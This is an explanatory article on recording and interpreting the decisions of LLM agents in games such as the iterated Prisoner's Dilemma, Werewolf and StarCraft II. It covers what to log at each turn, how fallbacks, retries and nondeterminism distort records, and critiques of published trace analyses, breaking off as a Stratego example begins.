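# Tracking the decisions of LLM agents in games: how to record play, find changes of strategy and judge explanations of them

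## The agent's decision loop and what counts as a strategy

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text in response. To make one play a game, researchers write code that describes the current position in words, sends the description to the model, reads a move from the reply and carries it out, repeating this loop until the game ends. The model and this code together form an LLM agent. Decision-trajectory tracking means keeping an ordered record, called the decision trajectory, of everything that passes through the loop during a game, and using it to work out when and why the agent changed its way of playing.

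The problem arises even in a very simple game. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a model play thirty rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is mid-sized and reasons in writing before it answers. Its opponent was a program that always cooperated. In one game the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected in every remaining round. Under the game's payoffs, it finished with 136 points and its opponent with 21. Thirty rounds of mutual cooperation would have given each 90.

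The list of moves doesn't explain what the model did in round eight. The opponent had done nothing new, and the history the model received differed from the one in round seven only by an extra line showing that both players had cooperated. To learn more, we need the exact text the model received, its reply, and the way the code extracted a move from that reply. Even these may not be enough, because they don't show what the model would have done if it had received a different text.

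### One turn of the loop

The game state is everything the game software holds, including all past moves, the scores, the opponent's program and the fact that play will stop after round thirty. The observation is the part of the state that the agent can access. The code uses the observation and the history to compose the rendered prompt, which is the exact text sent to the model. In round eight, the prompt contained the payoffs, the round number, the moves of up to ten recent rounds and a statement that the game had a 70% chance of continuing for at least one more round. It also included an instruction to think step by step about the opponent's likely move and the model's own long-run interest.

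The model then writes its response, which in this set-up had to end with a line such as "FINAL ACTION: Defect". The code looks for that line and extracts the parsed action. The game software pairs it with the opponent's move, awards the agent 5 points and the opponent 0, and adds the round to the history. The loop then starts over with the updated history as the new state.

An odd move can come from any of these steps, including the routine ones. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of six strategy games, found that the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct couldn't follow the instructions well enough to produce valid actions, and it scored zero in several scenarios. When a response contains no legal move, some programs substitute one, called a fallback action. In a list that records only moves, a fallback action looks the same as a move the model chose.

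A game has partial observability when its state includes relevant facts that the agent can't see. In Stratego, these are the identities of the opponent's pieces, and in Werewolf, they are the other players' secret roles. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players see every move, but neither sees the rule the other follows or the real length of the game.

The code can also leave information out of the prompt. With a window of ten rounds, the prompt in round eighteen lists rounds eight to seventeen, so it omits all the earlier mutual cooperation and shows only rounds in which the model defected and collected 5 points. The prompt also has no slot for earlier reasoning, so the round-nine prompt includes the model's move from round eight but not the reasoning behind it. The defections in rounds eight and eighteen may therefore have largely unrelated explanations.

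Tang and colleagues write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. For their simpler games, the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} p(a_t \mid s_t, f_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $f_t$ the feedback from the game, and $T$ the rule that produces the next state. The factor $p(a_t \mid s_t, f_t)$ is the agent's contribution and $T$ is the game's. The formula is a little generous to the agent, because it makes the action depend on the state, while the model only ever gets text that the code has made from part of the state. For tracking purposes the rendered prompt belongs in that place.

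### The game and five ways to play it

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the usual payoffs. The first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row.

| | Opponent cooperates (C) | Opponent defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect (D) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection is the better move whatever the opponent does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that repetition changes the problem, because players can reward or punish each other for earlier moves.

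Here, a strategy is a rule that gives the player's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history of play. Five strategies come up constantly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* defines all of them. To follow any of these five, a player needs to know only the previous round. In the table below, CD means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected.

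| Strategy | Round 1 | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect (ALLD) | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger (GRIM) | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS) | C | C | D | D | C |

TFT copies the opponent's last move. GRIM cooperates until the opponent first defects, then defects in every later round. WSLS repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had human players specify their strategies and found that ALLD, TFT and GRIM made up the majority.

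### When a new action is a new strategy

A strategy shift is a change in the rule, not a new action that the old rule already prescribed. In an early experiment, reported in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every round after. GPT-4 never cooperated again. A GRIM player would do the same without changing its rule, even though a chart of the moves looks like a turn from friendly to hostile play. So would a WSLS player, which switches to defection after the opponent defects and then keeps defecting because each defection earns 5 points. The two rules prescribe different moves only after a round in which both players defect, and that could not happen here because the program defected only in the first round, before GPT-4 had started defecting.

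*Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports experiments in which people built models to fit histories of play. When several strategies fitted equally well, people tended to infer the punishing ones, so someone reading GPT-4's moves would probably infer the punishing strategy GRIM.

The opening case is even more ambiguous. Its record of seven cooperations followed by twenty-three defections fits at least three explanations. The most natural is that the agent switched from ALLC to ALLD at round eight. But the agent could also have played WSLS throughout and defected once at random in that round. The defection would earn 5 points, so WSLS would repeat it, and the opponent never gives the agent a reason to stop. The record also fits a single fixed rule, "cooperate seven times, then defect".

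The underlying difficulty, as Romero and Rosokha (2023) point out in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, is that only choices are observable, not strategies. Before round eight of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible histories. A strategy specifies a choice for each of them, but a single game shows the player's choice after only one.

Strategies that involve chance make it even harder to interpret a single move. When Romero and Rosokha let human players build rules that included probabilities, a majority did so. One rule that their interface allows cooperates with a probability of 90% in the first round, 93% after mutual cooperation, and never less than 72% after any other outcome. Against an opponent that always cooperates, this rule has about a 46% chance of defecting at least once in the first eight rounds, so a lone defection in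 round eight would be weak evidence against it. In the opening case, however, twenty-two more defections followed. The chance of such a run under this rule is below one in a trillion, so almost all the evidence against a steady, mostly cooperative rule comes from the rounds after round eight.

Nobody retrains an LLM agent's model between rounds, so the function from prompts to probabilities of responses is the same in every round. In that strict sense, the agent has only one strategy. The idea of a strategy shift becomes useful only once an analyst picks a family of simple rules, such as the five in the table, and asks whether one rule fits the whole game or whether the play before and after some round needs different rules.

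The strategies that an analysis finds depend heavily on the family of rules it allows. Romero and Rosokha describe two groups of economists who analysed data from the same experiment with human players. One group allowed only rules without chance and estimated that 55% of the players used TFT. The other allowed a type of rule that randomises after the two players have chosen differently, and estimated that 90% used that type. When Romero and Rosokha ran the second group's method on their own data, it ranked this type among the most popular, although none of their participants had built a rule of that type.

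### Three meanings of "why did it change?"

Someone who asks why the model defected in round eight may want to know what reason it gave, what information changed its decision, or what belief or goal it acted on. These questions have different answers and require different evidence.

What the agent said is the easiest to get. Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. It often contains a stated reason, meaning what the agent offers as grounds for its action. An agent can also give a stated reason afterwards, if asked. *SODE* (2026), a study of social dynamics among LLM agents, prints a typical one from the model Qwen3, playing with the same payoffs. Let $p$ be the probability that the opponent cooperates. Cooperation then earns $3p$ on average and defection earns $5p + (1-p) = 4p + 1$, which is larger for every $p$, so the model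 defects. This arithmetic is right for a single round, though it ignores how the opponent may respond later. It would be close to worthless as an explanation of a *switch* to defection in round eight, because the inequality also holds in round one and so can't account for the seven rounds of cooperation before the switch.

A good stated reason may not be the real one. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the action, whether or not the reason is correct. If a model mistakes a tit-for-tat opponent for one that always defects, writes this down and defects because of it, its stated reason is false but faithful. A stated reason may be unfaithful, even if it is sound, when the model settles on defection in its first few sentences and then writes an argument for it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reasoning models did settle their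 decisions early in the chain of thought, and the later text had little effect on the answer.

A piece of information in the prompt made the difference to an action if changing it would have led the agent to act differently. This can be tested even when the agent doesn't explain its choice. Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a single token per round, so their record contains no reasoning. But when they added to the prompt that the other player can sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round three, whereas before it had defected to the end. Details with no strategic content may matter too. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) sets out an experiment to check this, which keeps the payoffs fixed over a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma while varying the persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the history.

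Information can also change an agent's stated reason without changing its action. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compares Llama-4-Scout's reasoning with different amounts of history in the Traveler's Dilemma, another game that pits individual gain against cooperation. With eighty rounds of history in the prompt, the model summarized the long run of cooperation and named tit-for-tat. With less history, its reasoning stayed closer to immediate retaliation. It cooperated in both cases, so anyone tracking only its stated reasons would have recorded a change of mind.

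That leaves the belief or goal behind the action. A belief here is the agent's estimate of something hidden in the game, whether the agent states it or researchers decode it from the model's internals. In the opening case, the obvious candidate is an estimate of the opponent's strategy, which affects whether the agent should cooperate or defect. If the game really continues with a probability of 70% after each round, steady cooperation with either an ALLC or a GRIM opponent earns an expected 3/0.3 = 10 points from now on. Steady defection earns 5/0.3, or about 16.7, against ALLC. Against GRIM it earns 5 once and then 1 per round, for an expected total of about 7.3. An agent that cares only about its own points and is choosing between these two courses should defect if it thinks the probability of ALLC is above 2/7, or about 29%.

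Seven rounds of mutual cooperation can't help the model tell ALLC from GRIM, since both strategies would cooperate in every one of those rounds. So if the model's estimate shifted from GRIM towards ALLC between rounds seven and eight, the history didn't justify the shift. The model's goal could also have changed. An agent that wants the highest joint total keeps cooperating even if it is certain that the opponent is ALLC, because mutual cooperation yields a combined 6 points a round and exploitation yields 5.

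An agent may also fail to act on a correct belief. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, against a program that alternated between the two options. When asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 got the pattern right from round five onwards but kept choosing its own preferred option. It began to alternate, from round six, only when it had to predict the program's move before choosing its own. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's action depended on the estimate they elicit from it.

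### Where the practice comes from

Akata and colleagues mostly reported scores and rates of defection, and the game benchmarks of that period relied on win rates or task completion. Tang and colleagues object that most models have success rates near zero in the harder environments, so these scores barely distinguish one agent from another. Their DSGBench, released in March 2025, made decision-trajectory tracking a named component alongside the scores, recording decisions with the game situation in which they occurred. Its own comparison of benchmarks credits the earlier AgentBoard with looking at trajectories too. A win rate would not record opening choices like those in one DSGBench example from the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, where an agent built workers, a supply building and a second base but put nothing into defence, which left it exposed to an early attack.

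## What to record at each decision

DSGBench's six games differ widely in how much play there is to record. An average game of Street Fighter III, a fighting game, has 24 rounds of interaction. Werewolf has 32, and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, has 60. Civilization, where players develop a society from ancient times onwards, has 141, StarCraft II has 450 and Stratego has 1,270. Rerunning the longest games to recover something the log missed is slow. Tang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o takes about 90 hours on StarCraft II and 70 on Stratego. A second run also may not reproduce the first.

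The code has four modules. DataCollector loads the settings for the game and the agent. GameEnv defines the legal actions and the observations, and advances the game when the agent moves. HistoryTracker records the progress of the game, the model and the details of the match. GameManager starts everything up, then passes each observation to the agent and each action back to the game.

For each decision the system stores the observable state (units, resources, past events), the opponent's recent actions, and goals that it infers from the model's chain of thought. It also sorts the action into a type, such as resource allocation or unit production, using rules specific to each game. The goals and types are interpretations, so the log should also hold the original text, which an analyst would need to redo the work if the sorting rules turned out to be wrong. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for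 High Energy Physics* (2026), on LLM agents in particle physics, sensibly treats the trajectory as the observation and grading as a function that researchers apply to it later, and calls for a record full enough to grade again without rerunning the model.

### From the state to the move

The trajectory formula in the previous section is DSGBench's single-level version, which covers Street Fighter III, Diplomacy, Werewolf and Stratego. For StarCraft II and Civilization, Tang and colleagues split each turn into a micro action, which is local and tactical, and a macro action, which concerns larger matters such as how to spend resources. The agent's part of the formula then has two factors instead of one:

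$$p(u_t \mid s_t, f_t^{u})\; p(g_t \mid s_t, u_t, f_t^{g})$$

Here $u_t$ is the micro (tactical) action, $g_t$ is the macro (strategic) action, and $f_t^{u}$ and $f_t^{g}$ are the feedback at each level. The next state depends on both actions. The macro action also depends on the micro action from the same turn, although most people would expect the plan to come first. For an agent like this, the log needs to include both actions and their order, because the agent could build the same new army as part of a new plan or in reaction to a local fight.

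Both versions have the state $s_t$ where the prompt belongs. Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, write the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid x_t)$ instead, where $x_t$ is the prompt:

$$x_t = [M;\ \phi(o_t, \hat h_{t-1});\ A]$$

$M$ is a manual with the rules, $A$ is the list of available actions, and $\phi$ is the code that turns the current observation $o_t$ and some version of the history $\hat h_{t-1}$ into text. With this policy, DSGBench's single-level formula becomes

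$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid x_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Under the revised formula, the agent's action probabilities are the same in any two states that produce the same prompt, whereas the original formula allowed them to differ. An analyst who has stored only the state may therefore attribute a move to a fact the model never received.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, separates the text a model outputs from the action that the code parses out of it. The text is fully determined only once we fix the model's weights, the prompt, the decoding settings, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment. The table below lists what to record at each step and what can't be recovered later if that record is missing.

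| Field | Question that becomes unanswerable without it |
|---|---|
| Full game state | Was the move good, and were the agent's estimates correct? |
| Agent's observation | Could the agent have known the fact that seems to explain the move? |
| Rendered prompt | Which facts reached the model, and in what words? |
| Model version and sampling settings | Did play change because someone changed the model or its settings? |
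| Raw response | Did the code extract the move that the model named? |
| Separate reasoning field | What did the model write before it answered? |
| Parsed action | Which move did the code take from the response? |
| Retries, with the text of each | How many answers did the code throw away, and did they favour one move? |
| Fallback flag | Did the model choose this move at all? |
| Result | What did the agent have to react to next? |

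General-purpose logging tools cover part of the list. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes a format that separately records an agent's deliberation, its operations and their context. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, which now has conventions for calls to language models. The hidden state and the legal moves are specific to each game, so the game's code has to supply them.

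Many game experiments record much less. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) use FAIRGAME, a framework that builds a new prompt each round from a template and the full public history. The log they describe contains the players' personalities, actions and payoffs. They write that Option A in their Prisoner's Dilemma means defection. But in their baseline payoff table, two players who both choose A get 6 each, and a player who chooses A against B gets 0, which makes A the cooperative move. This may only be an error in the printed table. The logged payoffs would show which game the software ran, but only a rendered prompt would show which game the model was told it was playing, and every judgement about whether it cooperated depends on that.

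### A log that keeps the truth apart from the agent's view

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) describes one of the more careful logs so far. Its agents play nine-player Werewolf. The three werewolves know each other and kill at night. The good side has a seer, who can check one player each night; a witch, who can save or poison someone; a hunter, who may shoot under certain conditions when dying; and three ordinary villagers. During the day, everyone talks and votes on whom to throw out.

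Only the game engine holds the true roles. Before each decision, separate code collects what the player may know: the public events, the player's own private observations, who is alive and which types of action are legal. It passes these on as plain data, which the agent can't use to reach the hidden roles. The researchers add the true roles to the analysis only after the game. They can then check whether a vote hit a werewolf, confident that the voter couldn't look up the answer.

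The record includes an event log of speeches, votes, deaths, night actions and private observations. For each decision, a trace lists the agent, its role, the phase, the prompt version, a summary of the input, the parsed action, the number of retries, whether a fallback occurred, and sometimes token counts and response times. Quality flags mark outputs that needed repair. These flags can arise when the code checks each response. It first parses the action, then removes or rejects content that shouldn't enter the game (such as leaked role information), then tests the move against the rules, and supplies a safe legal move if the earlier steps fail.

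The log also includes "belief snapshots", and the name is a little misleading. They aren't estimates that the model stated or that anyone decoded from its activations. A separate program computes them from the events visible to each player. It keeps a probability $b$ for every possible role of every other player, and updates it after an event $e$ by

$$\operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{new}}) = \operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{old}}) + w(e)\, d(e,r)\, c(s_e)$$

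where $\operatorname{logit}(b) = \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$, $w$ is the weight of this kind of event, $d$ is the direction in which it points for role $r$, and $c$ is the credibility of its source $s_e$. For example, a villager who knows nothing should start with a 3/8 probability that a given other player is a werewolf. An event that adds 1 on the logit scale raises this to about 62%. Gao and colleagues set the weights by hand and don't claim that the probabilities are accurate. In some games the program ran silently in the background. In others the code put its top suspects or role probabilities into the prompt.

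The researchers ran 1,080 games with deepseek-chat, including 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds. The good side won more often when the prompt included belief information, taking 39.0% of games compared with 20.5% without it. The witch also became more careful. Without the information, she tried to poison someone in 29 games and hit a good player in 22 of them. With it, she tried in 11 games and hit a good player in 4.

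The rest of the record makes it hard to believe that the agents found the werewolves more often because they had better estimates. They picked the program's top suspect in only about 21% of the relevant decisions, although that figure would miss subtler influences, such as a more cautious speech. The good side won 25.3% of its games when only it got the estimates, and 31.3% when only the werewolves got them. The estimates also weren't very accurate, since in the games where only the good side had them, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random guess. A stronger prompt to follow the estimates raised agreement only from 25% to 28%, with no gain in wins over 80 games per version.

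Gao and colleagues leave the mechanism unresolved, partly because they ran their comparison games with a prompt designed around beliefs but with the beliefs removed, which may have handicapped those agents. They suggest testing a version with shuffled beliefs to check whether the content of the beliefs matters or only the presence of that section in the prompt.

The fields listed for their trace include a summary of the input and the parsed action, but not the rendered prompt or the raw response. The researchers also recorded the event log, the prompt version and the code version, so someone could perhaps rebuild the prompts, but there is no way to rebuild the raw responses.

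### What the prompt lets the agent know

Anyone rebuilding a prompt needs to know exactly how the code shortened the history. This varies among the agent templates of ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The standard template keeps the last ten messages, and a faster one skips the step in which the agent observes the game before it chooses an action.

A limit like this can produce what looks like a change of strategy. Suppose an opponent defects once, in round three, and the agent responds as GRIM would, by defecting from then on. With a window of ten rounds, the prompt in round fourteen lists rounds four to thirteen. It no longer includes the opponent's defection, so it shows the agent defecting for no apparent reason against a cooperative partner. If the agent now goes back to cooperating, this will look like forgiveness in a list of moves, but the agent may have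 switched only because the prompt no longer showed the defection it was punishing.

Some agents get a running summary instead of the full history. Wong and colleagues tested this by changing only the prompt. After each step, the model playing the game rewrote a summary of at most 25 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In Messenger, a grid game in which the agent must fetch a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy, DeepSeek-R1-14B's average score rose from 0.53 with the full history to a perfect 1.00 with summaries. With the full history, it had wandered back and forth. Of the other seven models, three improved by smaller amounts and four got worse. On a separate door-opening task, Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 0.80 to 0.40, but with only ten runs per version, that drop could be chance.

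Weaker models sometimes wrote in their summaries that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, and then stopped early because the task seemed finished. In a log of states and moves, the agent appears to quit for no reason. The rendered prompt shows why it quit, and a record of the separate call that wrote the summary lets us find the step where the error came in. Wong and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, by having a program write perfect summaries. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summaries and 0.57 with the program's.

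The record of each decision needs the exact text the model read, because even the layout of the same facts can affect how well it plays. Llama3.3-70B scored 0.67 on the same puzzle when the prompt described the pegs in ordinary sentences, 0.27 when it presented them as a dictionary (labelled lists of disks) and 0.22 when it used a grid of numbers. In the grid, some models mistook the −1 that marks an empty slot for a disk. A few models did slightly better with the dictionary, and these puzzles have no opponent, so the scores measure competence more than strategy.

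### The response and the missing reasoning

The record should also include every raw response, even those the code rejected. In ARC Prize's reference code, a response that isn't a valid action name ends the game with an error. The documentation suggests making the agent more robust by falling back on a random valid action or repeating the previous one. Both fallbacks distort the record, because random moves make a steady agent look erratic and repeated moves hide that the agent is failing. The documentation also advises storing the bad response in the reasoning field. That's much better than losing it, but a separate field would keep broken output from being mistaken for the agent's reasons.

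Retries can bias the results even when every final move comes from the model. For example, a model might cooperate half the time and defect half the time, but leave out the required last line in half of its defecting responses. If the code asks again until it gets a legal move, the log will show cooperation in two thirds of the rounds. Each attempt also needs a number, because an unnumbered retry in a game log could be mistaken for an extra round. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether LLM agents discriminate, a decision that failed and later succeeded can appear twice in the file, so the loading code keeps the usable row and reports how many duplicates it dropped.

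*AgentFairBench* avoids most parsing trouble by restricting each reply to a few fixed fields with no free text, but this leaves no rationale to study. By contrast, the log format of *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a reasoning field alongside the model's visible answer and tool calls.

The contents of the reasoning field depend on the provider. Some providers return a summary of the reasoning, and some return nothing. A summary may keep the main argument but leave out a move that the model considered and rejected, or the fact that it settled on its answer in the second sentence. It can also introduce errors, as the false game summaries above show. With only a summary, a researcher can't cut the original reasoning short or edit a step to see whether the move changes. If the provider returns nothing, the log may still contain a count of reasoning tokens, from which a researcher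 can tell that the model reasoned at length but not what about. It helps to record whether the reasoning is complete, summarised, withheld or absent because the model produced none, since an empty cell could mean either of the last two.

### Why a second run can give a different answer

Sending the same prompt again usually won't recover a missing response, because models normally pick each token at random from a probability distribution. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. DSGBench used a temperature of 0.2 and the Werewolf study used 0.6. At a temperature of zero, called greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token. The output should then be the same every time, but in practice it often varies.

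The cause is rounding. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

The order of addition changes mainly because the load on the server varies, according to a passage from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that Willison (2025) quotes. To save time, providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order. An agent's move in a game can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The paper also includes a simple test against another explanation, that the many parallel calculations on a graphics chip change the order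 at random. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on such a chip gives the same result every time, down to the last bit.

The differences are tiny, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change a token only when the top two candidates have nearly equal scores. But the rounds where cooperating and defecting score nearly equally are the ones that matter when looking for a change of strategy. Models that reason at length are more likely to be affected because they generate many more tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

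Researchers who run the model on their own machines can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab published routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on them in SGLang, a program for running language models. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt such routines. Through a commercial provider, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the random seed usually won't remove the variation, and the researcher can't log the other users' requests. The researcher can, however, send the unchanged prompt many times and count the answers. If the model defects in three runs out of ten, a single defection after an edit to the prompt is very weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

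### One turn with and without the fallback flag

In an invented example with the usual payoffs, the agent and its opponent both play TFT and have cooperated for eleven rounds. In round twelve, the agent's response reaches the length limit.

| Field | Record for round twelve |
|---|---|
| Full game state | Eleven rounds of mutual cooperation; 33 points each; the opponent plays TFT; play stops after round twenty |
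| Agent's observation | All past moves and scores, but not the opponent's rule or the final round |
| Rendered prompt | Stored word for word: payoffs, rounds two to eleven, and an instruction to end with a line naming the action |
| Model version and sampling settings | Exact model version; temperature 0.6; at most 1,000 output tokens |
| Raw response | 1,000 tokens that argue for continued cooperation and break off before the last line |
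| Separate reasoning field | Absent; this model reasons in its response |
| Parsed action | None |
| Retries | One, with the same prompt; the response broke off again |
| Fallback flag | Yes; the code supplied "Defect" |
| Result | Agent defects, opponent cooperates; the totals are now 38 and 33 |

In round thirteen the opponent copies the defection, while the agent copies the opponent's last cooperation. From then on they take turns punishing each other:

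| Round | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | D | C |

If the record left out the retries, the raw response and the flag, and gave "Defect" as the parsed action, the agent would seem to have defected against a cooperative partner without provocation and then started defecting every other round. None of the five standard rules would fit the whole game. An analyst who allows for occasional slips might notice that TFT explains every move except the one in round twelve. Another might conclude that the agent had started testing how much it could get away with. The moves alone can't show which analyst is right. Asking the agent may not help either, because the prompt in round thirteen lists the defection as the agent's own move, and the agent could easily make up a reason for a choice it never made.

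With the flag, the analyst can leave out round twelve when estimating the agent's rule, but must keep it in the history because both players reacted to it.

How long the damage lasts depends on the players. For a WSLS agent facing an opponent that always cooperates, it lasts to the end of the game, as it would after a random defection. A single fallback in round eight could therefore produce exactly the moves of the DeepSeek game in the previous section. Nothing suggests that a fallback occurred in that game, but a list of moves couldn't rule it out.

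## Reducing a long log to the decisions that matter

A log that keeps every field for every decision is too long to read. An average game of Stratego in DSGBench would leave 1,270 prompts, each with a full board, and at least as many responses. Someone has to choose which decisions to look at, and a bad choice can make a weak explanation look strong. Tang and colleagues publish their diagnoses of what went wrong in several games alongside excerpts from the traces they relied on, so we can check how well the excerpts support the diagnoses.

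### How DSGBench condenses a game

The method describes each decision by its action type, its context (the state of the game and the agent's objectives at that moment) and its outcome (the decision's effect on the progress of the game).

The software determines the action type in two steps. It first infers the decision from the commands the agent sends through the game's programming interface, then applies sorting rules specific to that game. The context covers the opponent's actions only within a sliding window, so it can lose an early event that still matters, such as a promise made several game years earlier in Diplomacy. The analyst can quickly search the goals inferred from the chain of thought.

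To find the stretches of a game worth reading, Tang and colleagues plot metrics over time. For StarCraft II they show three curves for each of four games. One is the efficiency of resource utilisation:

$$\text{EER} = \frac{\text{resources spent}}{\text{resources collected}} \times 100\%$$

The other two measures are the number of effective actions per minute and "grounding accuracy", the share of attempted actions that succeed. If EER falls, the agent is piling up resources it doesn't use. It might be saving for something expensive, or the game might be rejecting its orders. If grounding accuracy falls at the same time, that suggests the game is rejecting orders.

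The paper then puts selected decisions into tables by stage of the game (early, mid, and mid to late), with the agent's reasoning beside the moves. The Stratego table covers five rounds (18, 186, 459, 642 and 1,200), about 0.4% of an average game. The method section offers "rapid identification of critical decision points" but never defines "critical", so another analyst couldn't reproduce the selection.

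All six models date from 2024 or earlier: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The benchmark's findings about their abilities are therefore out of date. For example, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, describes code that lets a 24-billion-parameter model reliably finish full matches of Diplomacy without special training, where previous work had needed frontier models or fine-tuning. But the problems with reading a trace don't depend on the model's age.

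Tang and colleagues draw three general conclusions from their traces, each illustrated with one game: agents stick to long-term plans and miss immediate needs (StarCraft II), handle incomplete information badly (Stratego), and forget important events in long games (Diplomacy).

### StarCraft II: did the agent neglect to expand?

In one example, from the mid-to-late part of a game, the agent plays as the Protoss, one of three races. The printed trajectory has five decisions. In the first four, the agent builds a Gateway, which produces troops, and a Photon Cannon, which defends the base. It also trains a Stalker, a combat unit, and researches better air armour. Tang and colleagues conclude that the agent focused too much on upgrades and fortification and missed its chance to expand, but the fifth decision is "EXPAND TO NEW RESOURCE LOCATION".

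The agent may have written an order that the code couldn't carry out. The prompt gives it 72 actions to choose from, and "expand to new resource location" isn't one of them. To expand, it has to order a Nexus, the Protoss main building. This explanation is quite plausible, because a sample response in the same appendix includes "BUILD WARPGATE", which isn't on the list either. If it's right, the agent saw the need to expand but failed to name a legal action, which is a problem with following instructions rather than planning.

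But an analyst might also have paraphrased a legal order for a Nexus, in which case the diagnosis would be wrong. Or the line might have come from the "Suggestions" field next to the trajectory, which includes advice to consider "new resource locations", and then the diagnosis could be right. The raw response and the parsed action would show which explanation is correct, but the example includes neither.

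The "Suggestions" field is more confusing in the mid-game example, where the agent trains a Sentry, builds a Robotics Facility, trains an Immortal, builds a gas extractor and researches ground armour. The suggestion is to diversify the army with "advanced units like Sentries or Immortals to counter threats". The caption of the StarCraft table describes such entries as suggestions for optimizing performance, which makes them sound like advice from the analyst. That would be strange advice, since the agent has just ordered both units.

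The agent almost certainly wrote the suggestions itself. The prompt tells the model to make suggestions about strategy, units, economy and technology, and then to choose five actions based on them. A sample output is headed "LLM Suggestions & Decisions". This is unclear in the printed trajectories because they put the decisions before the suggestions. The agent first proposed Sentries and Immortals to counter threats, then ordered one of each.

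This weakens the claim that the agent didn't adjust to an advancing enemy. The agent may have reacted too late or too little, but the example doesn't include the size or position of the enemy's army. The example also omits the outcomes, although they are one of the method's three parts. An Immortal is built at a Robotics Facility, which the agent had ordered only one step earlier, so unless the agent already owned one, the game probably rejected the order for the Immortal.

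The "Strategy" field is also easy to misread. The model is prompted to *infer* its own side's strategy from the current situation, so the field contains the model's interpretation of its position. It may not describe a plan the model was following, although Tang and colleagues write of agents clinging to "predetermined strategies". In one sample from the start of a game, the model writes that the strategy is "currently undefined", and in another, thirteen minutes in, that it "appears to be a balanced approach".

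We would need several responses in a row to show that an agent stuck to a plan despite a growing threat, but each of the StarCraft examples seems to come from a single response. The prompt requires five actions per response, and in the sample traces these are numbered from 0 to 4 under one game time, as they are in the examples.

The earlier description of an opening with a second base and no defence is better supported, because none of the opening's five orders is defensive. But the trajectory ends before the attack that supposedly punished the agent.

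### Stratego: did the agent forget about bombs?

In Stratego, each player has forty pieces, and their ranks stay hidden until they fight. When two pieces fight, the weaker one leaves the board. Bombs can't move, but they destroy any attacker except a Miner, which defuses them.

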